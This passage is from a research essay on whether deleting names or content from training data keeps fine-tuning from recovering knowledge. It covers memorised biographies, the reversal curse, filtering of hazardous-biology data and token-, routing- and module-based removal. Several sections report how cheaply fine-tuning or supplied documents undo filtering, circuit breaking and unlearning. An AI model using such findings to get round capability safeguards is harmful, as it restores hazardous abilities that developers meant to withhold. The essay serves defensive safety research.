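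A painter's style depends less on such connections, since each of Karsten's pictures shows much of it. But for the same reason, Deeb and Roger's test is unsuitable for style. They note that the test doesn't work for abilities such as programming, which are hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another. Training a model on half of Karsten's paintings teaches it a good deal about the other half, so testing for her style still requires a control model.

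As in the comparison with password locks, nothing in a label-stripped model suppresses Odile Karsten's style, so training on a few harmless examples has no suppression to remove. Such training could not bring back her name either. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model never recovered "Mark" from "Anthony" when the pair had appeared only once, and a dataset without Karsten's name never pairs it with her paintings.

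## Facts that are stored but cannot be extracted

A language model can memorise a sentence word for word and still fail to answer a question about it, even after fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of similar questions. Experiments with invented biographies show this most clearly, and are the best evidence that a missing or badly placed name can make something a model has learned impossible to extract by fine-tuning.

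### Reciting a biography without being able to use it

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each person had one six-sentence biography that presented these facts in that order. The full name appeared only at the start, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and later sentences used a pronoun. They trained a small language model from scratch on these biographies alone. After 540 passes over the biographies, the model predicted the start of each fact with over 99% accuracy when given the text before it.

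They then fine-tuned the model on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested it on the other half. As in Deeb and Roger's test, one person's answers can't be inferred from another's, so correct answers had to come from the biographies. The model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer would have scored nearly 3%, mainly because about one person in seven works in New York. The model did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name, but still got only 33% of them right.

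After full fine-tuning, the model could answer nearly every question about the people it was fine-tuned on, so the fine-tuning itself had worked. LoRAs of many sizes also failed on the other half of the people, and a model more than five times as large failed too, even though it had seen each biography 1,350 times.

What helped was varying the biographies in the original training. The facts and the number of training steps stayed the same.

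| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on people held out from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's activations as it read a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, then nearly 100% of the time. The model had learned something like "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta" instead of "Anya works at Meta". When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person,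 classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the first fact appeared.

The researchers also replaced every pronoun with the person's full name, without changing the order or adding biographies. This raised the accuracy of early predictions of the employer from about 1% to 53%, which is direct evidence that the name affects where a model stores a fact. In another test, the classifiers received only the person's name, and their accuracy closely tracked how well the model answered questions after fine-tuning.

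### The name as an address

These results suggest that a model can store facts about a person under their name. But a model that reads from left to right can use anything earlier in the text to predict the next word, so it doesn't have to use the name.

Identifying one person among 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits of information. The birth dates had 67,200 possible values, so a date alone supplies about 16 bits, and on average about 1.5 other people share it. Almost nobody shares both the birth date and the birth city, so by the third sentence the model can predict the rest of the biography without using the name. When the facts are shuffled, only the name always comes first, which probably explains why shuffling helps so much.

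Other texts can also teach a model to use names this way. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia instead didn't solve the problem. Adding questions about half of the people to the original training also worked, with 86.6% accuracy on the other half.

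Ordinary web data describes many people in many ways and contains plenty of questions and answers, so 9.7% is probably much too low an estimate for a model trained on it. But both remedies depend on the name being in the biography. If a developer has deleted it, the model has no name to associate the facts with. If the developer had replaced the name with an opaque code, the model could associate the facts with that code, as happened when "City 50337" stood in for Paris.

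Later work supports the importance of variety. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* describes a large gap in accuracy after training on repeated statements, which the 2026 study narrowed to 3 to 4 percentage points with varied examples. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that low variety can impair a model's ability to generalise even without fine-tuning. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that explaining the same material from a different conceptual angle improved factual recall more than paraphrasing did, so rewording may not be the best kind of variety.

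### The reversal curse

Even when a fact is stored under a name, a model may be able to recall it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on invented facts, each worded in 30 ways. Some put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave the exact answer.

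| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers prompted the model with a description that had followed the name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so asking many times would not have helped. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help either. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure was in applying that logic to stored facts. Similarly, when asked about real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

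Training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A, but not A after B. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, found the same failure in models trained from scratch. Even when the prompt gave all six facts about a person, the models almost never produced the first name. The result was the same with five varied biographies per person, with similar questions in the original training, and with larger models and up to 5 million people. Accuracy improved only when some of the facts came before the first mention of the name in the biography. Repeating the name later didn't help, presumably because the model could copy it from earlier in the text.

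Changing the original training can reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that such methods work only if training makes the model predict the missing name. Their evidence suggests the model then stores the two directions as separate entries. Someone who has only the finished model can't use these methods, because they would need the original text to train it in the other direction.

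### A text that gives the name last, or never

Suppose an invented exhibition catalogue is the only text in a language model's training data that gives these facts about Odile Karsten: "The painter was born in Ostend in 1931. She trained in Antwerp and taught in Ghent." The catalogue might name her at the start, only at the end, or not at all. The experiments suggest the following results.

| Position of the name | "Where was Odile Karsten born?" | "Which painter was born in Ostend in 1931 and trained in Antwerp?" |
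|---|---|---|
| At the start | Works if the model saw enough variety | Fails |
| At the end | Fails | Works if the model saw enough variety |
| Nowhere | Fails | Can't produce her name, but may say that she taught in Ghent |

If the name is missing, someone could try to restore it by fine-tuning the model on "Odile Karsten was born in Ostend in 1931". To say where she taught, the model would have to link her name to her birth, and her birth to Ghent. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested questions like this on models trained with reworded and shuffled biographies. The models answered one-step questions almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on two-step and three-step questions. Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning raised accuracy on them to at most 8%. Fine-tuning on that one sentence would therefore probably not make the rest of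 the catalogue available under her name.

A model that writes out its reasoning might avoid this by first stating the birthplace, then using it to recall the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a similar workaround. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8%. However, it could find the previous verse of the Bible by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. They attribute this to the many online texts that print the number both before and after the verse, which let the model recall either one from the other.

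The problem is worse if facts about one person are spread over several texts, because without identifying labels the model may be unable to tell which facts are about her.

Deleting names also leaves facts accessible to people who know other details about a person. In the invented biographies, birth city, university and major have 6 million possible combinations, so about 98% of the 100,000 people would have a combination that no one else shares. A model trained on the biographies without names or birth dates could still learn to predict an employer from those three details. Someone who knew a former classmate's details could put them in a prompt to find out where the classmate works.

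There is little direct evidence on records with the names removed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried to recover patients' names and associated conditions from a model trained on hospital notes, and simple methods recovered nothing meaningful. But they tested for associations with names, so their result doesn't show what removing names achieves. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, is also a weak test, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a similar model mostly failed to answer questions even about people named in its training data, except when the answer was a single word or several independent words.

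### Larger models and better ways to ask

Large models still store facts that they can't readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the fact, typically about 100 words. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best models at the time, could complete 95% to 98% of the facts. The researchers then asked ordinary questions in both directions, with two wordings for each, and required the model to get all four right. Without reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 26% to 34% of the facts.

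The wording of the question made no significant difference, unlike the wording of the training text in the small models, but the rarity of the fact mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it could recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Models could also recognise the answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests, even when they couldn't produce them.

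Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the reasoning models had missed, but only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. It also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. The best models still could not recall 11% to 12% of facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning greatly expanded what models could recall, but that a model that invented facts while reasoning was more likely to end with a wrong answer.

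Reinforcement learning can also make recall more reliable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes rewarding a model's rare correct answers until it gives them consistently. As with the password-locked models, this requires the model to answer correctly some of the time. If it assigns Karsten's name no higher probability than any other name, as in the reversal experiments, it will almost never produce a correct answer to reward.

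In a test with larger models, access to stored facts also depended on what the user already knew. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. It inserted invented biographies into the training data of some models and left them out of the data for matching control models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 16 copies of a biography could supply missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. Training on paraphrases instead of exact copies improved name-only accuracy when the biographies were repeated many times.

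The best evidence that fine-tuning can overcome the problem comes from *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), in which Wu, Das and colleagues made language models memorise invented facts with a meaningless token in place of the relationship. For example, "Gene Finley", the token and "Cody Ross" stood for "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned a model on ordinary sentences about half of the facts. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 76%, including on facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data. For facts about books and their authors, fine-tuning on a single example raised accuracy to about 75% on new wordings of the question.

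However, the method failed when the models had memorised pairs of names with no token between them. It needed a label there, although an opaque one was enough. The missing label in this experiment was also the relationship, while the person's name always came immediately before the answer, so the model had no birth date or university to use instead. Reversed questions remained difficult. Even after fine-tuning on reversed examples for some of the people, accuracy on one relationship rose from 0% to only 26%.

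### Why a style is different from a birth date

A birth date is arbitrary, so a model can't infer it from facts about other people and has to connect it to something that identifies the person. Karsten's 600 paintings, by contrast, act like 600 reworded versions of the same biography. A model can therefore learn her style without her name, although it may still merge the style with another word, as in the label-masking experiment.

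The biography experiments are therefore weak evidence that removing a painter's name from the training data would stop light fine-tuning from recovering her style. They are much better evidence that it would stop someone who knows only her name from extracting facts about her, such as where she studied or which painting she finished first.

Many abilities combine both kinds of knowledge. A model could learn general laboratory techniques from thousands of documents without topic labels, because the same steps recur in different words. The temperature for one reaction, mentioned in a single document that no longer names the compound, is more like a birth date. Fine-tuning might easily bring out the techniques but not recover the temperature.

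## Removing the content as well as the label

Developers can also delete the content itself before training, and the results give a rough upper limit on the protection from deleting only the label. The control model described earlier was trained without the content, and T_absent is the effort needed to teach it the ability. A label-stripped model has seen everything the control model has, plus the unlabelled content, so bringing out the ability should normally take no more than T_absent. If T_absent is small, removing the label can't offer much protection either.

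### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about hazardous biology. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 specialist terms. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else.

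A model could score 46% on the original benchmark for this knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
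| Hazardous biology, options not shown | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| General ability, average of four benchmarks | 56.05% | 55.53% | – |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when the options were hidden. Its general ability barely changed. In the first row, some of its remaining lead over guessing may come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by later training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations when an unwanted topic comes up. The articles probably wouldn't help a label-stripped model either, so distinguishing it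 from a filtered model requires a test that uses the removed content.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already has suitable text could reverse the filtering with less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments, fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more training steps cost very little, but they expect the shortage of good training text to be the main obstacle. They point out that the datasets and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make.

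Someone who wants to imitate Odile Karsten hardly faces that obstacle, because they can probably find a few dozen of her paintings. Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model learned painters' styles from about 22 paintings each, so deleting all of Karsten's work from the training data might not delay an imitator for long.

The experiment also favoured the filter because the list of banned terms, the fine-tuning text and the main test questions all came from the same benchmark. The researchers therefore knew exactly what to remove. A developer with a vaguer target would probably miss more of the relevant content.

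### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on scientific abstracts. The filtered models answered these questions well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone against several other attacks. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract.

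They note that this may not help an attacker much, since someone who can find the right document for the model can also read it. A model would help more if the attacker had to piece an answer together from many documents, but the test didn't measure that case.

Text in the prompt would give a label-stripped model information, and it could also bring back related content that the model had learned without a name, as the opening of a sentence did in the experiments with artificial grammars. A filtered model can use only the information in the prompt and what it learned elsewhere. Comparing the two models on the same prompts would therefore show how much unlabelled content the prompts had brought back.

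*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences for models with public weights. It also warns that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. This gap matters most for capabilities that a model can assemble from harmless content.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Other teams had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to attack. To find out why filtering had worked better for biology, O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from these teams, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful requests and answers.

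The researchers suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for what they call propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. Propensities are tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. An insult requires no rare facts, so a model can learn nearly everything it needs to write one from ordinary text. Seeing toxic text may even help a model learn what to avoid.

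O'Brien and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is fairly thin. The two experiments used different tests, on models that differed in size and training. One test checked whether a model could identify the right answer, while the other used a second language model to judge whether the tested model had complied with a request.

A painter's style is partly like a rare fact and partly like a tendency. Karsten's style comes from 600 pictures among six million, as a rare fact might, but its colours and outlines also appear in other people's work. The easier it is to build the style from those other pictures, the more it resembles a tendency, and the less the developer gains by deleting her paintings.

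### Filtering individual words

Deleting a whole document because of a few sentences wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping knowledge of biology. They used a small classifier to label which tokens were medical.

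A language model normally learns by predicting every token x_t from the ones before it. The researchers changed this to

L = − Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. Suppose a training sentence says "She took insulin before lunch", and the classifier marks "insulin". In the first variant, the model reads "insulin" when predicting "before lunch", but training never rewards it for predicting "insulin" itself. In the second, the program also replaces "insulin" with a special blank token, so the model never sees the word in that sentence.

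Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medical text. The slowdown was about 7,000-fold for the largest model trained with blanks and about 30-fold with whole-document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

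Restoring the knowledge takes much less extra work than a 7,000-fold slowdown might suggest. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical articles until they matched an unfiltered model, using a model unlearned with RMU, the method that disrupts activations, as a comparison. The model trained with blanks needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one that could read medical words needed 3 times as many, and the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many.

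Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar comparison and found a smaller benefit from blanking. The table shows how much fine-tuning text each model needed, relative to a model of the same size trained on filtered documents.

| Treatment | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Filtering documents | 1 | 1 |
| Medical words readable but never predicted | 2 | – |
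| Medical words blanked | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | – | 20.4 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained on filtered data, which explains why RMU did better in their study. The difference between the two studies' blanking results is harder to explain. The teams may have removed different amounts of text, and each measured fine-tuning against its own unfiltered models.

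Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to reach the unfiltered model's error on medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text in their longest attacks, but their models were larger and they tested factual questions instead of prediction error. A model can probably reduce its error on medical articles quite quickly by learning how such articles are written, without learning many facts. T_absent for the same subject can therefore vary greatly depending on whether the target is prediction error or factual knowledge.

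### How close blanking comes to deleting labels

Blanking, like label removal, takes words out of a document and leaves the rest, but it also removes content. Rathi and Radford wanted their classifier to mark whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", so that the model would lose what a passage said about medicine as well as the names of the things it discussed. In the invented catalogue about Karsten, the same approach would blank her birthplace, her birth year and the schools where she taught, whereas label removal would blank only her name.

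The 7,000-fold slowdown is therefore evidence about removing content in small pieces. Deleting only names should have a weaker effect, because the model would still learn from the surrounding text. To measure this, someone could blank the names of diseases and drugs but leave the descriptions of symptoms and treatments, then compare the result with that of full blanking.

The variant that lets the model read medical words is even further from label removal, because it keeps the label where a user would put it. A language model trained this way can still learn what tends to follow "insulin", but it isn't trained to produce the word. The reversal curse suggests that it might be able to go from a name to a description but not from the description to the name. The treatment would change nothing for an image model, which reads captions and never has to predict them, so Karsten's name would work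 as before.

The blank token may also act as a coarse label, because it replaces every medical word, much as "person" replaced every painter's name in the cleaned captions discussed earlier. Rathi and Radford trained small classifiers on the models' activations and found that filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A model can apparently recognise that it knows little about a subject without having learned the differences within it.

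The blanks also made refusal training more effective. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with blanks refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that refusing is easier when the model only has to detect unfamiliar words.

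Filtering depends on accurate classification. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier in larger models, but reduced performance on other subjects.

### Using labels to confine an ability

Another approach keeps the labels and uses them to control which part of the network learns something, so that the developer can later delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a general way to do this. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient, so that examples with a certain label change only a chosen region of the network.

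They first tried it on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network, trained to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone, succeeded on 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4.

Leaving out half of the digits would not have achieved this. The researchers found that an ordinary network trained on only five digits could also compress and reconstruct the other five quite accurately, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Similarly, a model may be able to learn Karsten's style from other paintings if they contain its elements. Routing could in principle separate such an ability more completely than filtering, although digits are a very simple case.

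Labelling some content can also affect where a model learns related content that nobody has labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its internal state, over a range of layers. Increasing that number made the model write about California. The number also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento", an effect the researchers call absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region, and the model then uses those features on similar unlabelled examples, so training is less likely to create them again elsewhere.

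Absorption gives routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which included forests, and tried to remove its ability to write about forests. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When they labelled every story, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and when the researchers allowed for this, routing was no more robust than RMU.

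They also tested a model with 700 million parameters, labelling only 20 specialist words from one scientific field. After deleting the region, they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two documents from the field. Its error on the field remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. The difference was nearly as large when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the labelled words. However, retraining on only two documents from the field is a very light attack.

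Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. If g is the gradient for a labelled example, training uses

(g_region, g_rest) → (g_region, 0)

so the example can't directly change any weight outside the region. On some of the other examples, the program switches the region off, which teaches the rest of the network to work without it. After training, the researchers set the region's weights to zero.

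They applied this to biology articles while training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned that model and several comparison models until each matched an unfiltered model's error on biology.

| Model | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
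| Region deleted after training | 92 million tokens |

The new method was as hard to reverse as the strictest filter and kept more knowledge of the related subjects. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Some of the resistance may reflect the model's slightly weaker overall performance. Reversing filtering took about seven times as much text as reversing RMU in this experiment, compared with 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's, so these ratios depend heavily on the model and the data.

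Shilov and colleagues also tested what happens when labels are missing. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to a part they could delete. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the part that remained after deletion had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining part in larger models than in smaller ones, but all the models were tiny by current standards.

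### One model with removable modules

A developer might want some users to have an ability and others not to. Filtering would require training a separate model for each group. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get several versions from one training run by adding small modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject:

h_out = Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in)

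Here E_1 is the main network in that layer and is always on. The other E_i are the modules, and m_i is 1 if the developer has switched module i on and 0 otherwise. Text labelled with a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Switching a module off removes most of what the model learned about its subject.

In an 800-million-parameter model with four restricted subjects, including cybersecurity and an uncommon programming language, the modules matched filtering in what they kept and what they removed. Producing the five versions the researchers wanted took five training runs with filtering and one with the modules. The modules added at most 10% to the number of weights in use in the layers they modified. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, the modules' results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed abilities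 more effectively as models grew.

The researchers also tested a simpler alternative, in which they trained a model without any of the restricted subjects and then trained a separate LoRA on each one. This performed as well as the modules when all the labels were correct, but performance usually fell when several LoRAs were active at once.

The modules had a much clearer advantage when half of the training data had no labels. Each model's score was the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same error, so a lower score was better on the subjects the researchers wanted to remove. On those subjects, the modular model scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRAs both scored 0.85. Filtering and LoRAs treat unlabelled text as ordinary text, so the main network learns from it directly. The modular model seems to absorb much of it into the right module.

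The fine-tuning test in this study used only about half a million tokens per subject, and the researchers expect more text to restore some of the lost ability even in filtered models. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anyone who releases the weights would have to delete the restricted modules first, since users could otherwise switch them back on.

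In Karsten's case, the developer would keep her name during training and use it to send what the model learns from her paintings to a separate module. If the developer deleted her name at the start, they would lose the easiest way to identify her paintings during training, and the model could learn her style anywhere in the network. None of these studies tested routing on a model that generates pictures from captions, so it is unclear how much of a painter's style would end up in the module.
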